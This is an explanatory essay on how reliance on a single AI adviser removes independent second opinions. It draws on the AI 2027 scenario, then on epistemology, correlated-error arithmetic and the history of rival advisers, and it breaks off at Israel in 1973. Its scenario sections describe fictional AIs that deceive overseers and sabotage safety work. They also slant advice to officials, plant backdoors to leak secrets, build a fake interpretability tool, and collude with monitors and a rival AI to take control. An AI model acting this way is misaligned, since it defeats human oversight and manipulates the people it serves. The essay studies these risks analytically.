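# One AI System Advising Every Official and the Loss of Independent Second Opinions

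## The adviser that AI 2027 describes

A second opinion is advice from another adviser on the same question, sought as a check on the first. A cabinet member who doubts her staff's reading of a crisis can call a colleague in another department, and his answer helps because he has different staff and has read different papers. If one AI system advised both offices, he might only repeat the advice she had already received.

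*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, depicts a government in that condition. It describes month by month how AI might develop from mid-2025 until it outdoes people at every mental task, and what follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Vice President JD Vance read the forecast, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

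AI 2027 has two endings. The "race" ending was written first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In it, AI systems gain control of the American government and, in 2030, kill nearly everyone. The "slowdown" ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The adviser that most senior officials share is part of the race ending.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 invents an American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain trains a series of AI models and can run many copies of each, called instances, at once. Agent-1, which follows a public model called Agent-0, is especially good at helping with AI research, and from then on each model helps to build the next. Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027. Agent-4 outperforms human AI researchers by September, with 300,000 copies at work. By then, when people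 at OpenBrain say that Agent-4 thinks something, they mean the whole collective of instances, which share a memory and common aims.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developer, OpenBrain, intended. OpenBrain wrote the intended goals and rules in a document called the Spec and tried to train the model to follow them. According to the AI Futures Project, this failed because training could tell honest claims from false ones only in a fairly narrow range of tasks, and elsewhere could only reward claims that looked honest. Most of what a cabinet secretary wants advice about falls outside that range. The difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks already appears in Agent-3, which passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks. On politics, however, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows that the user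 disagrees, in which case it agrees with the user.

OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 (in the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 against). Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

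### How Agent-5 comes to advise most of the government

People at OpenBrain get used to taking advice from an AI well before Agent-5 exists. From June 2027 the company increasingly uses Agent-3 for strategic decisions, including how to divide its resources and manage its relations with the government. The managers are sceptical at first, but they relax as Agent-3 builds up a good record on short-term decisions. That is a sensible way to judge an adviser, but it gives them little basis for trusting its advice on decisions whose results nobody will see for years. The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him. In August he wonders whether the AIs might be doing the same, and OpenBrain reassures him.

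In AI 2027, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, as 400,000 copies that share one memory bank and act as "a near-perfect hive mind". The government gets access in December. Access is expensive and limited to a few people, including the leading figures in Congress, Cabinet-rank officials and the heads of the military. Almost all of them spend hours every day on video calls with Agent-5, which appears as a charismatic avatar. Within a few months, according to AI 2027, the collective knows about everything important that happens at OpenBrain or in the American government. By then most senior officials trust its advice, and they would feel its loss like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. A much wider circle in government, the media, the military and business gets less capable software and smaller AIs, which Agent-5 has designed.

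Agent-5 uses this position in mostly undramatic ways, slanting its advice and trading favours between offices. AI 2027 gives the example of Agent-5 telling an official, "I've heard from Senator X that she's interested in such-and-such", and adding that she might go along with the official's agenda if the two of them worked with her. Human aides say this kind of thing all the time, but Agent-5 also works for the senator. The official can call her to check, and she may well confirm her interest, but if she too spends hours a day with Agent-5, it may have persuaded her to take that interest in the first place.

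The slant in Agent-5's advice is even harder to prove. A few critics in the story notice that it arguably plays down the arguments for actions against its interests. Their evidence is circumstantial, and other people dismiss them as conspiracy theorists. To prove their point, they would need to know what an honest, equally capable adviser would have said, and no official has one to consult.

By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. It convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the generals overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States. Once both countries start to arm, each side's new weapons give the other reason to think its adviser was right.

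According to a footnote in AI 2027, officials who handle classified material use small clusters of Agent-5 copies on extra-secure enclaves, and OpenBrain has specially trained these copies to keep secrets. But Agent-5 has built in subtle backdoors, so a copy that comes across a crucial secret can pass it to the rest of the collective without getting caught. The copy in a general's enclave is therefore not a separate adviser, though he might reasonably regard it as one. The footnote does not mention the collective sending instructions to these copies, but copies that already share its aims would need few.

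Another footnote describes officials who refuse to use Agent-5. Some refuse on ideological grounds and are branded luddites, while others have more mundane reasons and become "dinosaurs". Both groups lose out to rivals who use it. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview podcast episode, that anyone in government who sees others getting far more done with the AI will feel pressure to use it too. The refusers are also the colleagues whose advice most clearly does not come from Agent-5, so the government loses an independent second opinion each time one of them loses a post to a rival. Ordinary ambition is enough to cause this, without any plot, provided that using Agent-5 really does help a career.

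Human bureaucracies contain people who dislike the policy or one another, and outsiders learn a good deal from their quarrels. AI 2027 supposes that the Agent-4 collective is much more homogeneous than any human organisation and has nothing like the same internal factions. In the scenario, a single copy does not mind being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research. The drive to survive and gain influence belongs to the collective and its larger subdivisions. This description is of Agent-4, but Agent-5, which has one goal, leaves even less room for factions. If this is right, an official could not count on a disaffected instance to do what the whistleblower did with the memo. However, the homogeneity is a premise of the story, which AI 2027 uses to justify referring to "Agent-4" in the singular and does not support with measurements.

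### The checks that remain on paper

OpenBrain keeps Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitoring everything, including Agent-5. But Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 is also cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor, so Agent-2, the weakest of the three, does most of the monitoring.

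AI 2027 rules out building a cheaper and cleverer Agent-3 with the methods that turned Agent-4 into Agent-5, because Agent-3 does not understand the methods well enough and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to do the job would defeat the purpose. Humans can still read all of the code, but they cannot understand it. Agent-5 has also built a fake tool for inspecting a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign.

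The other American developers start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In July 2027 they release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They also press for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but too late, because the President is already on its side. OpenBrain responds by releasing a cheap version of Agent-3 that outclasses all their models. In August the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the other developers' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. Oddly, the race ending doesn't mention these developers after that. A company half a year behind could still have offered a much weaker adviser, and an official with a question about Agent-5 might have found it somewhat useful.

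Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, sees what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 at the humans' expense.

In AI 2027, people are the only remaining source of second opinions. The safety researchers have repeatedly predicted disasters that have not happened, and they are now the butt of jokes. When one of them says that people cannot trust the AIs, someone replies that the safety arguments look convincing and nothing bad has happened so far. When he objects that superintelligent AIs wrote those arguments, the other person loses patience and tells him that he is grasping at straws. Even people who are suspicious of Agent-5 often mellow after long conversations with it, so some of them have in effect consulted the adviser about their doubts.

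In the slowdown ending, the committee locks Agent-4's shared memory. Investigators then catch isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. But in this ending, too, officials come to rely on one AI adviser. The President effectively closes the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. By February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most decisions past a new model, Safer-3, and the President consults it on geopolitics.

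The committee adds one safeguard by letting all its members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every conversation with the models, so that no member can get secret help in plotting against the others. The AI Futures Project is concerned here that a person who controlled such an AI could have it give political competitors advice that seems helpful but secretly serves that person. A shared adviser can therefore be dangerous even if the AI has no aims of its own. Safer-3 turns out to be trustworthy, but Lifland told AXRP that OpenBrain's people cannot be sure of this because they have had only a few months to test their improvements.

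### How much the authors claim

In AI 2027, Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, but far better than the best human lobbyists, and its advice really is better and quicker than anyone else's. AI 2027 says a superintelligent AI might be able to talk anybody into anything, but treats this as uncertain and leaves it out of the story. AI 2027 also says the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 had no more skill at politics, strategy or charm than a typical corporate lobbyist.

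That last claim looks too strong. Officials would hardly spend hours every day with a lobbyist of average ability, and refusing to see him would not end their careers. But a weaker version is persuasive. Once most senior officials rely on the same adviser, it can steer them without being exceptionally eloquent, because nobody of comparable standing is arguing the other side.

The date needs a similar correction. According to a November 2025 note on the web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' single most likely (modal) year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication. Their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update shortened its timelines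 slightly further.

The scenario's details are less certain than its outline. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs end up with. AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writing began in early 2024. The field looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the lead would have required changes throughout the text. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind. He told AXRP that more companies would mean more centres of power able to check one another. He also suspects, without being sure, that trust is winner-take-all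 and that the government would end up with a favourite. Good rival advisers could then exist, but hardly any officials would use them.

An official who receives advice from Agent-5 might well want somebody to check it, whether the year is 2027 or 2035 and whether one company leads or three. She might also wonder who else she could have asked.

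## What makes a second opinion independent

Lahno's *Challenging the Majority Rule* gives the example of people who fear they have a serious disease and ask several specialists for independent diagnoses. "Independent" can mean at least four things here. Two advisers are independent in source if neither has heard the other's answer and they did not both copy it from the same third person. They are independent in evidence if they rely on different observations, such as two separate scans. They are independent in error if a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to make the same mistake. They are independent in interest if they do not both stand to gain from the same wrong answer.

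Independence of error matters most to people who have to act on advice, because it determines how much two advisers' agreement should reassure them. The other kinds of independence matter mainly because advisers who lack them tend to be wrong on the same questions. A doctor who has read a colleague's report may overlook what the colleague overlooked, and two consultants paid by the same drug company may both overrate its drug without lying. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that interests can distort sincere opinions too, such as those of an expert witness who regularly works for the defence in one type of lawsuit. A shared interest is also hard to detect from past advice, since two advisers can give accurate advice and disagree with each other on every question except the few where they want the same answer.

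### Doctors, copies and rival models

Two doctors who read the same scan are independent in source as long as the second has not seen the first one's report. Patients can easily lose this independence without knowing it, because doctors in the same clinic talk to each other, as Cardiff University's *Depending on others for knowledge* observes. Even if the doctors have never met, they are reading the same image, so both will miss a tumour hidden behind a rib. A second reader can catch what a tired first reader missed, but fixing a bad image takes a new scan. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this problem for a decision-maker who believes her experts' opinions are dependent because they share information.

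When an AI model answers the same question in two fresh conversations, it produces the second answer without access to the first. The answers are independent in that narrow sense but in few others, because both come from the same trained network, with the same training data and whatever aims training produced. The wording may still differ, because the software usually picks each word with some randomness, and an official might mistake this variation for a second independent opinion.

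*Belief Dependence* (2019), by the philosopher Zach Barnett, uses an example to show why random variation is not enough. Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, and if she is good at logic, he is right more often than not. But anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Variation in a model's answers may be more informative, since they may well vary more on questions where the model is likely to be wrong. If the official asks again in the same conversation, however, the model's input includes its earlier answer, so the two answers are no longer independent even in source.

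An official could also instruct one copy to argue for a military strike and another to argue against it. This can be useful because the second copy may raise a problem that the official can have somebody check, such as the nearest runway being too short for the aircraft. But the copy's opposition is not evidence against the strike, because the instructions guaranteed it, and a copy told to find fault will find some in good plans as well as bad ones. Different instructions make more difference if the copies also get different documents. If one copy reads the intelligence files and the other reads the trade figures, their evidence is partly independent, though they still share the same underlying network. Much the same is true of the Agent-5 copies on secure enclaves in AI 2027.

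Two models from different companies come closest to two human advisers. The networks differ, neither model is given the other's answer, and the companies compete for customers. But the models may have been trained on much of the same public text, and if one was also trained on the other's output, they share a further common source. The companies' interests can also overlap. Both might gain from light regulation, for example, which an official could well ask about. How often such models make the same mistakes has to be measured, because coming from different companies is a poor guide to it.

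### Goldman's argument about followers

Goldman asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree about a subject she cannot judge herself. He argues that the number of experts on each side is not always a reliable guide, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a thousand of them give the novice no more reason to believe him than his opinion alone does.

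He proves this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. Call the disputed claim H and the guru X. When the novice learns that X believes H, she should multiply her odds on H by a likelihood ratio (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If she then learns that a follower, Y, also believes H, she should multiply again, this time by

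P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

A blind follower agrees with X in either case, so both probabilities are 1. Their ratio is then 1, and her odds do not change.

If an adviser is right 80% of the time and the novice starts with even odds, his "yes" raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If an equally good adviser with independent errors also says yes, the odds multiply by 4 again to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Agreement from someone who blindly follows the first adviser leaves her at 80%. Agreement from an assistant who never objects to correct work and catches half of the mistakes doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

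The argument also applies to followers who are not slavish. Goldman's more general term is a "non-discriminating reflector", somebody who is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if he goes along only 80% or 40% of the time. A colleague who accepts the AI's advice except when he is in a bad mood would be one. Although he sometimes disagrees, his agreement adds no evidence that the advice is right.

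Y's agreement counts as evidence only if he is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach his conclusion without X, as a second eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does. He may also listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. In the second case Y is not independent in source, but his agreement is still evidence because he might have found that an objection succeeded. An official can therefore show the first adviser's report to the second, if the second adviser is able and willing to find fault with it. She may lose something by doing so, since the second adviser might have approached the question differently without the report.

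Goldman thinks the number of experts on each side settles little by itself. A small group of reliable experts who think for themselves can outweigh a larger group, and he would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

### The replies of Coady and Lackey

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument and holds that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain his reasons in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute. Coady thinks Goldman wrongly holds the probabilities constant when they should change with what the novice learns. People who follow a weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's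 record all accept her forecast of a cold day, a newcomer has more reason to expect a cold day than if he had heard the forecast only from her. These people might even have been less useful to him if they had made their own forecasts.

Coady is right about the weather, but his example undermines Goldman's algebra less than he supposes. Suppose the newcomer starts with even odds on a cold day and thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin. Her forecast of cold then gives him 70% confidence. If he learns that she has a follower who can always tell good forecasters from bad ones, he can raise this to 90%. But such a follower is more likely to agree with her when she is right, because good forecasters are right more often. So, as far as the newcomer knows, the follower is not a non-discriminating reflector.

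The newcomer also gains only once. A second follower with the same ability adds nothing, and neither does the first follower's agreement with tomorrow's forecast. Similarly, an official who learns that a careful colleague takes advice from the same AI may trust the AI more, but she still has nobody checking what it told her this morning.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) distinguishes a belief that rests partly on a source from one that rests on it completely. Her point about partial dependence is fairly easy to accept, and Alves and Posselt illustrate it with two experts who both rely on a newly published book but also bring their own expertise to it. A novice who hears both has more to go on than if she had heard only one.

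Lackey makes a bolder claim about complete dependence. As Barnett reports it, she argues that a person can depend on a source and still exercise judgment, by assessing its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it. If Chad copies Beth's answer after double-checking it, or after only satisfying himself that she was worth copying, his agreement supports the answer. Lackey accepts that his agreement adds nothing if he did neither, but she attributes this to his irrationality. Somebody who would copy any answer, however bad, is no longer Beth's equal as a thinker, so the case doesn't show how to count the opinions of equals.

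Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of others tell it from how the chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. An onlooker should be undecided, because one of two equally good methods has failed and he cannot tell which. Because the millions all use the same method, they count as one adviser even if they discovered it separately and never met.

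Copies of an AI model are more like these people than like the guru's followers, because they can give the same answer without communicating. An official who confirmed that two copies had never communicated could still lack an independent second opinion.

Barnett's own test is that a second answer adds nothing if somebody could have predicted it with certainty from the first. This accommodates what is right in Lackey's examples, because nobody knows in advance whether Chad's double-checking will turn up a mistake. The test also applies to groups. Suppose Dawn asks three friends and adopts whichever answer most of them gave. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. Likewise, an aide who only reports the balance of opinion adds nothing for an official who has already heard those opinions, however good the aide's record.

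However, two advisers may agree often because both are usually right. If each is right five times in six, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. Barnett therefore defines complete independence separately for true and false claims. Given that a claim is true, learning that one person believes it must not change the probability that the other does, and the same must hold given that it is false. To test whether two advisers err independently, one has to look at the cases where one of them is wrong.

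### How many advisers a group is worth

Most real advisers fall somewhere between being copies of one another and being fully independent. When they estimate a quantity, the correlation between their errors is a simple measure of where they fall. Suppose N advisers each estimate how many missiles a country has, and each estimate is the true number plus an error. Over many such questions, the errors average zero and all have the same variance, s², which is the average squared error. Every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. If r is 0, one adviser's error tends to be no larger or smaller when another's is large. If r is 1, all the advisers make the same error every time.

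An official who takes the average of the estimates has an error of her own. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², so

variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

With n fully independent advisers, the variance of the average would be s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of advisers, meaning how many fully independent advisers would be as accurate as the group:

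n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, n approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Working mainly with normally distributed errors, they showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) is a note on their formula.

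| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 advisers | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The correlations in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves. At a correlation of 0.8, three advisers are equivalent to 1.15 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.22, and no number is equivalent to more than 1.25. Four-fifths of the variance comes from an error that all the advisers share, and averaging can only reduce the rest. Three independent advisers would cut the official's typical error by 42%, but at a correlation of 0.8, three advisers cut it by 7% and ten by 9%.

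The formula assumes that the advisers are equally accurate, but a less accurate adviser can be more useful than another good one if his errors are independent. Suppose an official already has one good adviser. Adding a second whose errors are independent but twice as large, and giving his estimate the right weight (a fifth), gives her the equivalent of 1.25 independent good advisers. She could get no more than that by adding any number of good advisers if everyone's errors had a correlation of 0.8.

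The officials in AI 2027 whose colleagues regard them as dinosaurs might therefore be worth consulting. But if the AI's typical error is a tenth of such an official's, consulting him adds only 1%. The calculation also assumes that all errors are honest and average out to zero. If the AI is slanting its advice on one question, its accuracy on other questions is a bad guide to how much weight that advice deserves.

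### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists have tested the human equivalent of asking one model twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people for numerical facts, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess at each answer, immediately from some participants and three weeks later from others. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But Vul and Pashler estimated that guessing again immediately helped only about a tenth as much as getting another person's guess, and guessing again after three weeks helped about a third as much.

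If a second opinion is worth a tenth of another adviser, the total is 1.1 advisers, which is roughly what the formula gives for two advisers at a correlation of 0.8. If it is worth a third, the total is 1.33, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The comparison is loose because Vul and Pashler used another participant as their unit, and participants who live in the same world and read the same newspapers do not have fully independent errors either.

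The three-week delay presumably helps because people forget their first answer and consider the question afresh. A new conversation with a model starts without the earlier answer, so an official does not need to wait. But during those three weeks a person also reads and talks to people, whereas the model's network stays the same unless the developer changes it. Asking the model a hundred times and averaging the answers will remove most of the randomness. The official will then have a fairly precise estimate of the model's typical answer, including any consistent error in it.

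### When advisers vote

Many questions that reach senior officials need a yes or a no, so officials can follow the majority of their advisers instead of averaging their answers. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. All three are wrong in only 0.8%.

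Now suppose that in 60% of cases the three advisers share a single judgment, which is right 80% of the time, and in the other 40% they judge independently. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right in 83.8% of cases, and all three are wrong together in 12.3%, about fifteen times as often as before.

The official cannot tell when her advisers have shared a draw, so their agreement is misleading. Independent advisers are unanimous 52% of the time, and if yes and no were equally likely to begin with, their unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. Advisers who sometimes share a draw are unanimous 81% of the time, but right in only 85% of those cases. When they split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time. She would probably feel much safer with a unanimous recommendation from them than with a divided one, although it is only slightly more likely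 to be correct.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for trusting majorities. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches certainty. With voters who are each right 80% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 98.8% of the time. But if in 60% of cases all the voters share a single judgment, which is also right 80% of the time, eleven voters reach only 87.5%, and no number of them can exceed 88%. Three fully independent voters do better, at 89.6%.

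Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than each adviser alone. Suppose that only advisers A and B are wrong in 10% of cases, only A and C in another 10%, and only B and C in a further 10%, while all three are right in the remaining 70%. Each adviser is right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.375, lower than the 0.6 in the shared-draw example, where the majority did better than a single adviser. Knowing how often pairs of advisers err together is therefore not enough for an official to predict how accurate a committee's majority vote will be.

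*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* applies such jury theorems to disputes among philosophers. It notes that people on both sides of the debate over whether the number of people holding a view matters had argued without estimating how much harm dependence does. They may have found this difficult to estimate because, as the examples above suggest, the harm depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number.

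Some patterns of error are better than independence. Barnett imagines that Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but look for opportunities to disagree. Two-thirds of the time they agree and are right, and in the remaining third exactly one of them is right. They never agree on a wrong answer, so anyone who hears them agree can be certain the answer is right. Barnett admits that this is unrealistic, but he thinks milder versions are common enough, for instance when two people have complementary skills and seldom make mistakes in the same area. Wright similarly argues in *Value of independence between experts* that a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis. An official who can add one more adviser should therefore ask where each candidate tends to go wrong, as well as how often.

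## What rival advisers and agencies do for a decision-maker

A rival adviser can be worth paying even if the official seldom follows his advice, because accuracy is only one of the things he provides.

A rival adviser can catch the first adviser's errors and has a motive to look for them. Air force officers who want money for bombers will read the navy's count of enemy submarines more suspiciously than the navy's supporters would. If the count is too high, they will probably find out why.

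A rival adviser can also expose the first adviser's interest. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, describes how the US Defense Department was paying United Launch Alliance an average of more than $400 million per launch. The department had little means of knowing whether this was too much until SpaceX offered launches to low Earth orbit for under $100 million. The two prices do not cover identical launches, but the gap was large enough to call the higher price into question. Similarly, a second general can explain how the army could manage without a weapon that the first one wants, though economic models suggest that this works best when the two have opposing biases.

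An agency that loses an argument usually keeps its staff and its plan, so the rejected option remains available if the chosen one fails. This costs money, and it is hard to defend paying for an alternative that nobody is using. According to Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Congress authorised a second engine for the F-35 fighter from a different manufacturer, but the House of Representatives voted in 2011 to stop funding one of the two.

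Rival advisers also let the official see that experts disagree. After hearing one confident adviser, she may not realise that the question is open. If she hears two who contradict each other, she can choose a policy she can reverse later, or pay for more information, even if she can't tell which is right.

Finally, a decision-maker can dismiss an adviser only if somebody else can do the job. The Defense Department could hardly threaten to drop United Launch Alliance while no other company could launch its most important satellites. In AI 2027, officials depend on Agent-5 so heavily that a threat to switch it off would be hard to believe.

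A rival may provide only some of these services. A retired ambassador who comes in one afternoon a month might spot an error but could not take over the department. A second consultancy with the same methods as the first would repeat its mistakes, but the official could still switch to it if the first overcharged or lied to her.

### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau (1969) thought that governments needed backups, though administrative reformers have usually regarded two agencies doing the same job as waste. His paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* begins with an emergency landing. Something had gone wrong with his plane's rudder, but the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate and landed safely.

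The arithmetic strongly supports him if failures are independent. As Acquisition Talk points out, a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. If every step has an equally good backup, the whole process succeeds 99% of the time. In *Parallel Systems*, which Farnam Street quotes, Jonathan Bendor applies the same reasoning to cars. If a braking circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

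However, either brake circuit can stop the car by itself, and the driver need not know which one has failed, whereas an official whose advisers disagree has to decide which of them to believe. Bendor's calculation fits advice best when the advisers' job is to raise an alarm. Suppose three agencies each miss one coming attack in ten, independently. All three will miss the same attack only one time in a thousand. But if each also gives a false alarm in one quiet month out of ten, officials will hear at least one false alarm in 27% of quiet months, and they may stop listening. If they instead act only when at least two agencies warn them, they will miss 2.8% of attacks and act on false alarms in 2.8% of quiet months, which is better than a single agency on both counts.

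Landau also argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. He regarded every new policy as an experiment that needs a control, so he wanted agencies to pursue competing strategies separately and at the same time. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this argument to the F-35, which has no real alternative for the Pentagon to compare it with.

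Landau's remedy works better for choosing aircraft than for deciding whether to go to war. A government can build two fighter planes and see which flies better, but it can't try both invading a country and not invading it. For decisions like that, officials can only compare what different advisers expect to happen.

Governments already contain much duplication. Doran cites an official count of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality and more than 100 for surface transport, and he attributes the overlap largely to congressional committees that want to protect and extend their territory. If he is right, overlapping agencies will tend to appear where committees want influence, which may not be where a single agency's mistake would do the most harm.

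### George's multiple advocacy and Destler's reply

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George proposed a way for presidents to make better use of disagreements among their advisers. Under "multiple advocacy", the president makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option, listens to the debate and then decides. George did not expect this to happen by itself, and a note in the paper gives an example from the Nixon years. Only the US Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political consequences of recommending a change, so the question did not reach Nixon until the White House formally requested a study. He then renounced the weapons.

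George sets three conditions for a debate among advocates. The advocates need roughly equal resources, which include competence, information, analytical staff, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. There must be enough time for a proper debate. And somebody close to the president, whom George calls the custodian, must manage the debate without taking a side. In practice this is usually the national security adviser.

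The custodian also watches for nine "malfunctions". Several involve agreement that is less reliable than it seems. The advisers may settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, or he may depend on a single channel of information. He may be impressed by a consensus without asking how firm it is or how the advisers reached it. A president whose whole cabinet consulted Agent-5 would be exposed to all three at once.

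*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) compares two decisions on Vietnam. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower had officials with different views argue in front of him and decided against sending ground troops. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson escalated the war after a process that narrowed his options and discouraged debate. According to a memorandum by CIA director John McCone, Johnson wanted no more "divisions of opinion" and wanted anyone who did not conform to policy removed. The comparison suggests that procedure mattered, but Johnson also inherited a much larger American commitment than Eisenhower had, so procedure can't fully explain why their decisions differed.

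In *Comment* (1972), a reply in the same journal, I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution objects that George defines the custodian's role carefully but pays little attention to how a custodian would get the influence to perform it. Robert Cutler, the Eisenhower aide whom George used as an example, seems to have had far less influence than the role requires. That influence comes mainly from the president's confidence, and presidents tend to trust people whose opinions they value. A custodian who hides his opinions may therefore find that nobody important listens to him.

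Destler also quotes Theodore Sorensen, an aide to John F. Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. The president will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member who has staked his prestige on a view, and will pay more attention to the person who must carry out the decision than to an onlooker. If Sorensen is right, a president will not weigh arguments equally just because their advocates have the same staff and time.

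George's *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972) lists further crises in which multiple advocacy seems to have restrained the president, including the Formosa Straits in 1954–55 and Laos in 1961. George chose these cases himself, so they are weak evidence of how often debate helps. In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), George and Eric Stern concluded that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but acknowledged that governments had applied them unevenly, which made them hard to evaluate.

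A less partial test came from the Carter administration, which followed George's model fairly closely in its first two years. Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (1988), examined four issues from that period, including arms control and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the model's basic principles sound, but the procedure did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. George wanted the custodian to stay out of the argument, but Moens thinks the custodian can help in such cases by joining it. He also advises presidents to appoint people with a reasonable range of opinions, because even a fair chairman cannot call on a view that no adviser holds.

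### Israel in 1973

Before the war of October 1973, one organisation, the Military Intelligence Directorate (Aman), told Israel's government whether its neighbours were about to attack. Aman had the only large staff of analysts. The Mossad ran agents abroad and passed on their reports but did not produce national assessments, and the Foreign Ministry's research department was small.

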